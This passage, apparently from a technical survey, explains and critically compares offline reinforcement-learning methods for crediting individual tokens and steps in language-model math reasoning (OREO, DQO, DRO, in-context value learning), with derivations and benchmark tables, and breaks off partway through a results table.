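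Uniform credit can get this wrong. If the stored solution with x is right and the one with n is wrong, a baseline of 0.5 gives +0.5 to one opening and −0.5 to the other. Under the soft Bellman equation, the last steps' credits of +0.283 and −0.717 already account for both outcomes, so the choice of letter gets zero credit.

An opening does earn credit when the value after it differs from the value at the start. If the second opening led to a dead end with value 0, the value at the start would be 0.477, and the first opening would earn 0.717 − 0.477 = +0.24. This is the +0.24 that method A earned in the earlier example with four solutions.

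### Gaps in the data

The equation determines the best policy only if training applies it to every possible step. If the stored solutions contain only the right last step, a value of 1 and an unchanged policy satisfy the equation, since 1 = 1 − 0.5 log(0.5/0.5). The optimum, with a value of 0.717 and a probability of 0.881 for the right step, also satisfies it. A problem whose stored answers are all right or all wrong can therefore train the value network without changing the policy.

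*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that treats the whole response as one action. It proves that the best policy and its value function are the only solution if the data cover exactly the responses that the reference policy could write. No stored set of text comes close to this coverage, so in practice the solution found depends on how the networks generalise.

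### How OREO trains

OREO, the method by Wang and colleagues, trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a separate value network $V_\phi$, which outputs one number after each token. It adds up the soft Bellman equation from the current token to the end of the solution, so that the intermediate values cancel:

$$V(s_t) = R_t - \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|s_i)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward still to come, which is simply the outcome reward.

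The sum has to include the current token's log-ratio. In the example above, the correct last step gives 1 − 0.283 = 0.717 and the wrong one gives 0 + 0.717 = 0.717. Without it, they would give 1 and 0, and no single value of the state could match both. One equation in the paper starts the sum a token later, but this looks like a misprint, because the value loss starts it at the current token.

The value network minimises the squared error in this condition, averaged over the T tokens of a solution:

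$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t + \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|s_i)}\right)^2$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the target is the outcome. The network therefore begins by learning how often each kind of partial solution succeeds.

The policy minimises almost the same expression:

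$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} + \mathrm{sg}\left[\beta\sum_{i>t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|s_i)}\right]\right)^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training uses the number in the brackets but doesn't adjust the policy through it. Each token therefore receives one gradient contribution, from its own error term. Without the stop-gradient, a token would also receive one from the error term of every token before it, so in a 500-token solution the last token would receive 500 contributions and the first only one.

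The regulariser $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference, computed over the whole vocabulary at each stored state and then averaged. Wang and colleagues add it to stabilise training. It also moves the solution slightly towards the reference, because the policy that satisfies the soft Bellman equation usually has a divergence above zero.

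The main experiments used β = 0.03, α = 0.01 and a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The 1.5-billion-parameter model made one pass through the data, and the 7-billion-parameter model made two. To save computation on the larger model, the researchers trained the value network with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. After training, the value network can also rank candidate steps during a search.

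### Credit within a single solution

Differentiating the policy loss gives the weight on each token. Up to a constant factor, the update raises the log-probability of token $a_t$ by

$$R_t - V_\phi(s_t) - \beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|s_i)}$$

The value after the token doesn't appear in this expression. At the start of training, when the log-ratios are zero, the weight is the outcome minus the predicted value before the token. The table shows these initial weights for the failed four-step attempt from the first section, alongside the credit under the exact solution of the soft Bellman equation at β = 0.03.

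| Step | Chance of success, before → after | Value difference | OREO's weight at the start of training | Exact soft credit, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the quantities | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the method | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.02 |
| 3. Slips in the arithmetic | 0.9 → 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.07 |
| 4. Reports the wrong total | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.93 |

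So on this one attempt, OREO at first penalises the good second step by the same amount as uniform credit. Two things correct this. First, other solutions that contain the same step mostly succeed, which brings its average weight to +0.4, as it does under uniform credit. Second, as the policy lowers the probability of the later bad steps, their log-ratios become negative, and subtracting them in the sum reduces the penalty on earlier steps. If β times the log-ratios of steps 3 and 4 had reached −0.8 and −0.1, the push on step 2 would be 0 − 0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4.

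OREO immediately differs from uniform credit at the end of the solution. The slip gets −0.9 because the value network predicted success just before it, while the wrong total gets only −0.1 because failure was already likely.

In the last column, where β = 0.03, a partial solution that the reference policy finishes correctly with probability p has a soft value of about 1 + 0.03 log p, unless p is practically zero. A state with a one-in-ten chance of success has a soft value of 0.93. The value is this high because, as Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Soft Policy Optimization*, the optimal policy for a small β is approximately the reference policy restricted to its successes. Such a policy would usually recover from the slip, so the slip lowers the soft value only slightly, and nearly all the blame falls on the point after which no recovery is possible.

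OREO's trained values are far from this exact solution. The value network gave 0.385 after the wrong line about Betty's money, which in the exact solution would mean a success rate of about one in a billion. The learned values probably still resemble ordinary success rates. This may be an advantage for credit assignment, since ordinary success rates drop at the mistaken step itself.

### DQO and soft actor-critic

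Ji and colleagues derived nearly the same losses differently, starting from soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. This method maintains a policy, a value function V and a Q-function Q(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s. It trains V and Q by reducing the squared errors in their Bellman equations.

Three networks would be expensive for a language model, but the optimal versions of the three functions determine one another:

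$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\pi^*(a|s) + V^*(s)$$

Ji and colleagues therefore replace the Q-function with β log π_θ + V_φ wherever it appears. (In their notation the reward includes β log π_ref, which is why the reference policy is missing from this formula.) In the example above, the right last step has Q = 1 + 0.5 log 0.5 = 0.653, and 0.5 log 0.881 + 0.717 gives the same number. After the substitution, the loss for the Q-function becomes a loss for the policy:

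$$\left(V_\phi(s) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} - r - V_\phi(s')\right)^2$$

This is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for a single token. Its weight on a token starts out as the value difference, so it would immediately give the good second step a weight of +0.4 if both value estimates are right.

In practice, Ji and colleagues replace V_φ(s') with a mixture of later value estimates and the observed outcome, set by a return weight λ. Their best results came at λ = 1, which leaves out the later estimates. At that setting, the DQO loss has the same form as OREO's. The remaining differences are that OREO adds its regulariser and DQO weights each stored solution by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it. Wang and colleagues agree that the two algorithms are similar and coincide in special cases.

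### OREO's results on GSM8K and MATH

Wang and colleagues compared OREO with other offline methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of how much OREO's lead could vary by chance with the choice of test questions. The estimate uses the test set sizes, 1,319 questions for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH, and treats the two scores as independent.

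| Method | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: MATH | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| *Lead over rejection sampling* | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| *Standard error of that lead* | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

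The leads on MATH are about two standard errors, which is reasonably clear, but neither lead on GSM8K is clear by itself. Still, all four leads favor the same method and are about the same size, which chance in the choice of questions would rarely produce. Comparing the methods question by question would likely give smaller standard errors, because both answer the same questions and probably find many of the same ones hard.

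However, it leaves out the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues report one score for each method, and in the experiments on Future Policy Approximation, scores differed by about a point between random seeds.

The difference in learning rates is a bigger worry. OREO and rejection sampling both used 5 × 10⁻⁶, while DPO used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and KTO used 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the smaller model. Oh and colleagues found that DPO's results can depend heavily on the learning rate, so OREO's lead over rejection sampling is better evidence for the method than its larger lead over DPO and KTO.

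### DQO's results

Ji and colleagues tested DQO on two general models, Gemma-1.1-7B and Qwen2-7B, and on a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-QwQ. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-QwQ on 4,096 long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, then trained it on 8,919 olympiad-level problems. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-QwQ: GSM8K | MATH | Gemma: GSM8K | MATH | Qwen2-7B: GSM8K | MATH |
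|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.57 | 58.56 | 39.65 | 17.04 | 76.19 | 53.74 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.03 | 71.40 | 53.60 | 21.74 | 84.15 | 57.50 |
| DPO | 82.03 | 68.16 | 63.46 | 23.18 | 85.35 | 58.68 |
| KTO | 78.62 | 61.26 | 50.49 | 18.56 | 86.35 | 58.84 |
| DRO | 79.91 | 66.92 | 62.92 | 24.56 | 86.73 | 58.50 |
| DQO | 83.01 | 74.22 | 64.51 | 24.90 | 87.95 | 59.14 |
| *Lead over the next best* | 0.98 | 2.82 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
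| *Standard error of that lead* | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

DRO (Direct Reward Optimisation) is the whole-response method by Richemond and colleagues. DQO scores highest in all six columns, but its lead is clear only on MATH with Qwen2.5-QwQ. DPO, a simpler method, trails DQO by 6.06 points there but by only 0.46 to 2.60 points in the other five columns. The runner-up varies by column.

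Ji and colleagues also sampled answers at random, five times per question. DQO scored highest in five of the six comparisons, while DPO beat it on GSM8K with Qwen2-7B, 85.67 to 85.13. The spread they report comes from repeated sampling of one trained model, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-QwQ improved from 14.33 to 25.33 with DQO and to 23.11 with rejection sampling. That competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of about two points is too small to rank the methods.

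The team also tuned DQO more than DPO or KTO. It tried five values of β for DQO and DRO but two for DPO, and reused DPO's chosen settings for KTO. It trained DQO for up to five passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint, but trained DPO and KTO for one pass.

The extra network makes training slower. On eight A100 GPUs, training Gemma or Qwen2-7B took about one hour with rejection sampling, four with DPO or KTO, six with DRO and eight with DQO. For Qwen2.5-QwQ, which writes longer solutions, rejection sampling still took about an hour, while DQO took twelve. Rejection sampling gave most of DQO's improvement on that model, so it is the obvious method to try first.

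Wang and colleagues ran one direct comparison between the two Bellman methods. The code for DQO wasn't public, so they wrote their own version and used it to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on OREO's data. DQO scored 75.1 on GSM8K and 49.4 on MATH, against 77.3 and 52.5 for OREO. The MATH gap is about three standard errors, so chance variation in the test questions doesn't explain it. But the reimplementation also scored below rejection sampling on MATH, whereas Ji and colleagues' own DQO beat rejection sampling on every model and benchmark. Either DQO depends heavily on its settings or the reimplementation missed something, so this result isn't a sound basis for ranking the two methods.

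### Tokens, steps or whole responses

OREO's loss can treat a token, a step or the whole response as one action. On mathematics, the whole-response version did worse than the token version. The step version did about as well as the token version, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network is not very accurate at individual tokens, which adds noise that a coarser unit avoids.

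This comparison is fairly well controlled, since all three versions use the same value network and data. The one remaining concern is the regulariser's weight, α, which Wang and colleagues chose separately for the step and whole-response versions because the losses have different scales. They tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. The whole-response version did best at 0.3, the largest of these, and might have improved further with a larger value.

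DRO offers a second comparison, because DQO becomes DRO when the whole response counts as one action. DQO beats DRO on MATH by 0.34 points with Gemma and 0.64 with Qwen2-7B, but by 7.30 with Qwen2.5-QwQ, which writes much longer solutions. This pattern is consistent with finer credit mattering more in longer solutions. However, DQO's weighting of stored solutions also contributes to its scores, so the size of the action may not explain the whole difference.

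Cohen and colleagues complicate these results by proving that, in their method, a condition on every token adds nothing to a condition on the whole response. The method has no value network and defines the value of a partial solution as the value of the prompt plus β times the log-ratios of the tokens so far. These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every token before the last, whatever the policy is, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The only remaining requirement is that the total for the whole response match the reward.

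The token version of OREO must therefore owe its advantage to the separate value network, which adds estimates that the policy's own log-ratios don't contain. Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason why those estimates are better. A policy scores all candidate next tokens from a single internal vector, computed before any of them is in the text, whereas a value network processes the new token together with everything before it.

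Experiments by Cohen and colleagues on programming problems support this reading. With a squared loss, adding targets for the middle of a solution made no substantial difference when those targets came from the outcome and the policy's own log-ratios. Results clearly improved when they added 50,000 solutions with success rates estimated from ten sampled endings at tokens chosen with the search from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Training on the same endings as ordinary complete solutions gave no improvement, so the benefit came from turning them into intermediate values.

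### Adding process scores to DQO

Because DQO can use a reward at any token, Ji and colleagues also tried adding rewards for good steps. They divided each failed solution into n segments and sampled 20 endings from successively shorter beginnings until at least one ending was correct. Each segment in that beginning received a reward of 1/n.

With Gemma, this raised accuracy from 64.51 to 65.04 on GSM8K and from 24.90 to 25.22 on MATH. Both gains are well within the error from the choice of questions. With random sampling, the MATH score fell from 24.84 to 24.70.

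The scoring rule may partly explain the small effect. A beginning earns the reward if just one of its 20 endings succeeds, so a beginning that contains an error can easily earn it. The added rewards also change the objective, since a solution with a wrong answer can now earn part of the reward. A better test would use the sampled success rates as targets for the value network, as Cohen and colleagues did, and leave the reward unchanged.

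### Related methods

DRO minimises the squared error in the whole-response equation and uses a separate network that predicts only the value of the prompt. Richemond and colleagues designed it for responses with a single rating, such as a thumbs-up from a user, and tested it on general instructions rather than mathematics.

The value term matters more with stored data. When a policy generates its own samples, subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average update, but with stored samples it changes the average too. Suppose the policy takes the right step 88 percent of the time, but that step makes up only half of the stored data. If the value estimate is too low, every stored sample gets extra positive weight, and training pulls the policy back towards 50 percent. If the estimate is too high, training pushes the policy away from everything in the data.

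Other methods don't use the separate network. Soft Policy Optimization estimates the value of each prompt from 800 samples before training starts. Cohen and colleagues compared it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used online method, on programming contests. Soft Policy Optimization solved more problems within ten attempts, but PPO solved more on a single attempt, with 8.4 percent against 6.3 percent for the version of Soft Policy Optimization trained on half stored and half fresh data.

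*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets the prompt's value from the policy's logits. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their overall level can represent a value. The loss has one squared error per trajectory. A 7-billion-parameter model trained online with this loss and four samples per problem averaged 1.3 points higher over six mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO. The theory also allows stored data, but the experiments didn't test it. *ShiQ* (2025) also takes values from the logits, but it applies a condition at every token, as OREO does.

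*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GN-IVO, a method that doesn't estimate the prompt's value. GN-IVO samples a group of solutions to one problem and cuts them all off after the same number of steps. It then trains the policy to make the beginnings of high-reward solutions more likely relative to the others. The prompt's value is the same for the whole group, so it cancels out.

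| Method | Unit in the loss | Separate value network | Offline or online |
|---|---|---|---|
| OREO | Token, step or whole response | Yes | Offline |
| DQO | Token | Yes | Offline |
| DRO | Whole response | Yes | Offline |
| ShiQ | Token | No | Accepts stored data |
| Soft Policy Optimization | Whole response | No | Online, with or without stored data |
| Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization | Whole trajectory | No | Online in experiments |
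| GN-IVO | Step, or token for general text | No | Online |

Choi and colleagues also ran OREO as a baseline, and it did much worse than in the original paper. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on four of five mathematics benchmarks did not change, and the fifth rose by 0.1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OREO raised the Minerva Math score from 27.0 to 31.6 but lowered the 2024 AIME score from 23.0 to 16.6. On three text-generation tasks, including summarisation, it scored below DRO with both models they tried, reversing the ranking of token and whole-response units on mathematics.

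In an important change from the original set-up, Choi and colleagues had the model write one new answer per problem during training instead of learning from up to ten stored ones. They blame the result on the difficulty of learning an accurate value at every step, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how accurate OREO's value network was.

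## When a learned value function can be trusted

Researchers can check a learned value network by comparing its predictions with success rates from sampled completions. Several groups that did this found that ordinary value networks can barely distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones. The more accurate the network is, the more training should rely on its estimates instead of the observed outcome.

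### Why outcomes teach values slowly

Twenty 500-token solutions to a problem contain about 10,000 partial solutions but only 20 outcomes. Standard training gives every partial solution in an attempt the same target, so if the attempt fails, the target is 0 both before and after the mistake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TPPO* that these targets are still right on average, because a partial solution's value is the mean outcome of all attempts that pass through it. But long partial solutions almost never recur, so the value network has to average over similar ones instead.

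A value network must recognise a right answer without the answer key and predict what the particular policy it evaluates will write next (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*). Mathematical ability isn't enough to predict what a policy will write. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that even GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had too little information about the model it was evaluating. They therefore include the model's size and recent average score in their critic's prompt.

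The value that the function should predict also changes during training, because the policy changes. Online methods refit the value network on new attempts. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning rate for the critic five times the policy's, and two passes over each batch instead of one, to help the critic keep up with the policy. A fixed dataset contains no new attempts, so an offline method can only reweight the old ones.

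A larger value network doesn't reliably help. Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs at each size. The error was similar at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. They suspect that a single pass through a network is too little computation for some value functions, so they had their critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. That critic improved more with size and varied less between seeds. But the theory behind their suspicion concerns worst cases, and I doubt we can learn much from it about a typical GSM8K problem.

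Shen and colleagues attribute more of critics' poor performance to how people train them. In their runs, the newly added output layer produced such large gradients that the usual clipping shrank the updates to the rest of the network. The starting policy also produced few long, correct solutions to learn from. After they addressed both problems, their method beat a modern version of GRPO on average with all four models they trained, two with 1.5 billion parameters, one with 35 billion and one with 397 billion. With the largest model, it scored 87.3 against GRPO's 85.1. So critics can be useful in very large models, although a better final policy doesn't show how accurate the critic was at any given step.

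### What the return weight does

The return weight λ sets how far training relies on the observed outcome. Let δ be the change in predicted value across one step, plus any reward that arrives there. The usual estimate of a step's credit adds up the changes from that step onwards and discounts the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

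A step's credit is just the change in value across that step when λ = 0. When λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, so the credit is the outcome minus the value before the step.

In the failed four-step attempt from the first section, the chance of success is 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and then 0.1, and the outcome is 0. The table compares an accurate value network with one that still predicts 0.9 after the arithmetic slip.

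| Step | Accurate, λ = 0 | Accurate, λ = 0.5 | Accurate, λ = 1 | Misses slip, λ = 0 | Misses slip, λ = 0.5 | Misses slip, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the quantities | 0 | −0.01 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.09 | −0.5 |
| 2. Finds the method | +0.4 | −0.03 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.18 | −0.5 |
| 3. Slips in the arithmetic | −0.8 | −0.85 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.9 |
| 4. Reports the wrong total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

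With accurate values, λ = 0 is best because only it rewards the good second step. With the faulty network, λ = 0 doesn't penalize the slip at all and instead penalizes the step that reports the total. At λ = 1 the slip still gets −0.9, because the outcome shows that something went wrong after a promising start. A single wrong value changes only the next step's credit when λ = 1, but it also changes the previous step's credit when λ = 0.

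The same weight, λ, can also set the value network's training targets. At λ = 1, the target for all four states in this attempt is the outcome, 0. At λ = 0, each state's target is the prediction for the next state, except for the last state, whose target is the outcome. The targets are then 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Training the network on its own later estimates is called bootstrapping. These targets are less noisy because they don't depend on how the rest of one attempt happened to go. But early in training the later estimates are nearly arbitrary, and information about the outcome has to spread backwards from the last state one token at a time.

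Language-model training usually applies λ once per token, so with λ = 0.95, an outcome 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Over a 500-token solution, λ = 0.95 therefore behaves much more like 0 than like 1.

### DQO with λ slightly below 1

DQO uses λ in both its value loss and its policy loss. Ji and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best and that results worsened quickly below it. Lowering λ to 0.95 on Gemma cut accuracy from 64.51% to 60.20% on GSM8K and from 24.90% to 22.60% on MATH. Both drops exceed two standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. When answers were sampled randomly, the drops were slightly larger on GSM8K and about the same on MATH.

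At λ = 0.95, DQO also scores lower than DPO and DRO on both benchmarks, though neither of those methods estimates the value of a partial solution. A token-level method that relies on a poor value network can therefore do worse than one that does not evaluate individual steps.

Part of the drop may come from how the training targets were weighted. For λ below 1, the target in the paper is a weighted average of predictions made one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on, but the printed weights don't add up to 1. They add up to 0.40 ten tokens before the end and only 0.05 one token before the end. If the training code followed the printed formula, it pulled the targets for the last tokens of every correct solution towards zero. However, the mistake could easily be only in the write-up.

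### Reweighting old solutions

Stored solutions show how often the old policy that generated them succeeded. Suppose that policy took the right last step half the time, and the current policy takes it 88 percent of the time. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the stored outcomes average 0.5. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each stored outcome by the ratio of its step's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. The right step gets a weight of 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 and the wrong one 0.12/0.5 = 0.24, which brings the average to 0.88, the current policy's success rate.

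DQO multiplies both of its losses by such a weight, computed for the whole solution $y$ and capped at the constant $e$, about 2.72:

$$w(y) = \min\left\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},\; e\right\}$$

The cap matters because the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 percent more likely, the solution becomes about 145 times as likely, and without a cap it would outweigh the rest of the batch. With the cap, however, the weighted average no longer exactly matches the current policy's average. In long solutions, the cap applies once the tokens are on average only 0.2 percent more likely.

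The weight has no matching floor. If each of the 500 tokens becomes 1 percent less likely, the weight falls to 0.007, so DQO nearly stops training on a wrong solution as soon as the policy has moved slightly away from it. The offline policy gradient also trains less on solutions that the policy has moved away from, but this takes effect far later because its weight depends on the typical token probability. Here that weight would fall by only 1 percent.

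Ji and colleagues tested the weights on Gemma by removing them from each loss in turn.

| Weights in the policy loss | Weights in the value loss | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 58.68 | 21.96 |
| No | Yes | 56.03 | 20.82 |
| Yes | No | 63.53 | 22.28 |
| Yes | Yes | 64.51 | 24.90 |

Removing both sets of weights lowered scores by 5.83 points on GSM8K and 2.94 on MATH. The weights in the policy loss account for most of the GSM8K difference. The weights in the value loss clearly helped only on MATH, and only when the policy loss was weighted too. The braking effect on wrong solutions may therefore explain more of the gain than better values do, but the experiment can't separate the two because it didn't measure the values.

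Weighting only the value loss gave the lowest scores in the table, though the difference from using no weights is small enough to be chance. A plausible explanation is that the weighted value network predicts the improved policy's success rate, while the unweighted policy loss still includes the old policy's failures. Most stored solutions then do worse than the network predicts, and training pushes the policy away from them.

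### How well ordinary critics rank steps

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues examined the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. Its value estimates for partial solutions were often wrong, and when they used it to rank candidate next steps, it barely beat random choice. Their method, VinePPO, instead estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling completions of it, and reached higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy. The experiments used models that are now old and trained them online, so the network had fresh data to learn from, which an offline critic lacks.

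The problem persists in newer models. In October 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues checked PPO's critic while training Qwen3-8B-Base. At each of five checkpoints they took 512 solutions, marked nine points in each, and sampled up to 128 endings from every point to estimate the chance of success there. The critic correctly predicted whether that chance rose or fell between neighbouring points 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

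In one example, a solution correctly writes that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly concludes that x = 0 is the only solution. The sampled success rate falls by 0.992 across that line, but the critic's prediction rises by 0.036.

Sampling noise lowers any critic's score on this test, since many true changes are tiny and their measured direction is partly due to chance. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison with a fixed policy, a standard critic scored just 51.19 percent when the test included only changes larger than one standard error.

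*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related pattern in preliminary experiments. The critic's value rose when a solution confirmed a result, but not at the earlier steps that produced it. The value also didn't fall when a solution made an error that later led to a contradiction. Some of this may be correct behaviour, since an error that the model usually catches barely lowers its chance of success.

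The remedy in *TPPO* still trains the critic only on outcomes, but has it predict a change for each token and add up the changes instead of predicting each value separately. The sum is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition. If a token is nine times as common in the policy's successful continuations as in its failed ones, it multiplies the odds of success by nine, which raises a value of 0.5 to 0.9.

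With the policy held fixed, this critic correctly identified the direction of 53.94 percent of changes larger than one standard error, against 51.14 percent for a standard critic with the same loss function. This is a small improvement on a poor score, yet the trained policies performed much better. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6 with PPO to 41.6 on Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5 to 45.9 on Qwen3-8B-Base. Either the small gain in directional accuracy adds up over many updates, or much of the policy improvement comes from something else, such as the smaller gradients that the researchers also observed.

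They also report that the share of credits with the correct sign rose by 15 to 20 points, but this measure provides little information about individual steps. At λ = 1, the credit is the outcome minus the value, so any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives positive credit to every step of a correct solution and negative credit to every step of a wrong one. A standard critic can score lower on this measure just by predicting values outside that range.

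Zhang accordingly treats learned critics as proxies for credit unless researchers calibrate them against sampled continuations or actual interventions.

### Showing the value network other attempts

In-Context Value Learning, which Manvi and colleagues introduced in November 2026, gives the value network extra context for judging a partial solution. Along with the problem, the network receives a set of other complete attempts at it by the same policy, each with its score. The policy never receives these attempts or scores, so it doesn't need them at test time.

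The other attempts help the network with both tasks. Suppose that, in the GSM8K problem where Beth shares 96 cookies, the attempts that divide by 16 scored 1 and those that divide by 12 scored 0. The network can then treat division by 12 as a bad sign without working out the answer. The attempts also show how this policy tends to continue and how often it recovers from its mistakes. Their average score alone is a fair estimate of the value at the prompt.

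If $\mathcal{I}^{-i}$ stands for all the scored attempts except attempt $i$, the network $V_\phi$ minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_t \left(V_\phi\big(s_t^{(i)},\, \mathcal{I}^{-i}\big) - R(x,y^{(i)})\right)^2$$

This is ordinary value training at λ = 1 with extra input. For right-or-wrong scores, Manvi and colleagues replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no result. They sampled 32 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, MATH and the larger DeepScaleR collection, and trained Qwen3-1.7B as the value network in one pass.

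### Why the judged attempt must stay hidden

If the value network were shown how the attempt it is judging turned out, it would copy that outcome, and no token would receive credit. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between token A, which leads to a right answer, and token B, which leads to a wrong one. The correct value before the choice is 0.5, so at λ = 1 token A receives a credit of +0.5 and token B receives −0.5. A network that has seen the outcome predicts 1 before A and 0 before B, so both tokens receive zero. At λ = 0 every token also receives zero, because the copied prediction never changes.

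The general requirement is that, once the state $s_t$ is known, the extra information $\mathcal{I}$ must be independent of the next token $a_t$. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, V_\phi(s_t,\mathcal{I})\right] = 0$$

because the value is then the same whichever token the policy picks, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's choices. Subtracting the value therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Separate attempts at the same problem meet this requirement. The judged attempt doesn't, since it contains the token.

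Manvi and colleagues also tested the leak by training three other value networks to imitate the in-context one and measuring how well their values correlated with its values on new solutions. A network that saw only the partial solution reached a correlation of 0.569, and one that also saw the correct answer reached 0.704. A network that saw the judged attempt and its score reached zero training loss, but its correlation on new solutions was zero.

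The last result is hard to reconcile with the description of the test, because a network that merely copied the outcome shouldn't have been able to match the in-context values perfectly in training. But the argument against leaking doesn't depend on that result. The other two results are more informative. They show that access to the answer helps, but that much of what the network lacks is information about the policy.

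### How accurate the in-context values are

Manvi and colleagues measured accuracy at nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 solutions, estimating the true value at each point from eight sampled endings. The table gives the squared error for each third of a solution.

| Value network | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the partial solution | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Also sees other scored attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

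The error drops by more than half in every third. The ordinary network does very badly in the middle third, since always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The test has only 48 points in each third. The reference values are also noisy because each comes from only eight endings. This noise alone can add about 0.03 to the expected error, so the late scores may be near the limit of what this test can detect.

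Giving the network more attempts improves its predictions, with diminishing returns. On two competition benchmarks, its prediction loss fell roughly as $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of attempts it was given, so doubling $k$ lowers the loss by about 10 percent. During training, giving the network 32 attempts led to a lower loss than giving it the correct answer.

The paper shows four solutions coloured by value. In one, the value drops when the model commits to a wrong counting formula, and in another, it drops when the model writes cos β − sin β = 1/2 instead of cos β − sin β = 0. In the other two, the value rises as the model corrects itself or switches to a better approach. These are selected examples, but they show the behaviour that PPO's critic lacked on the equation above.

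### From better values to a better policy

To test whether better values lead to better training, Manvi and colleagues gave each method 1,024 new solutions. For PPO, these came from 1,024 different problems, each with both correct and incorrect recorded attempts. They trained the value networks once on the earlier data and then froze them. They computed all the values in advance and ran PPO for two passes over the 1,024 solutions. Rejection sampling could also use all the earlier data.

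| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 | 80.89 |
| Rejection sampling | 13.02 | 72.45 | 47.81 | 81.41 |
| DPO | 14.53 | 73.20 | 46.71 | 82.61 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 | 84.95 |
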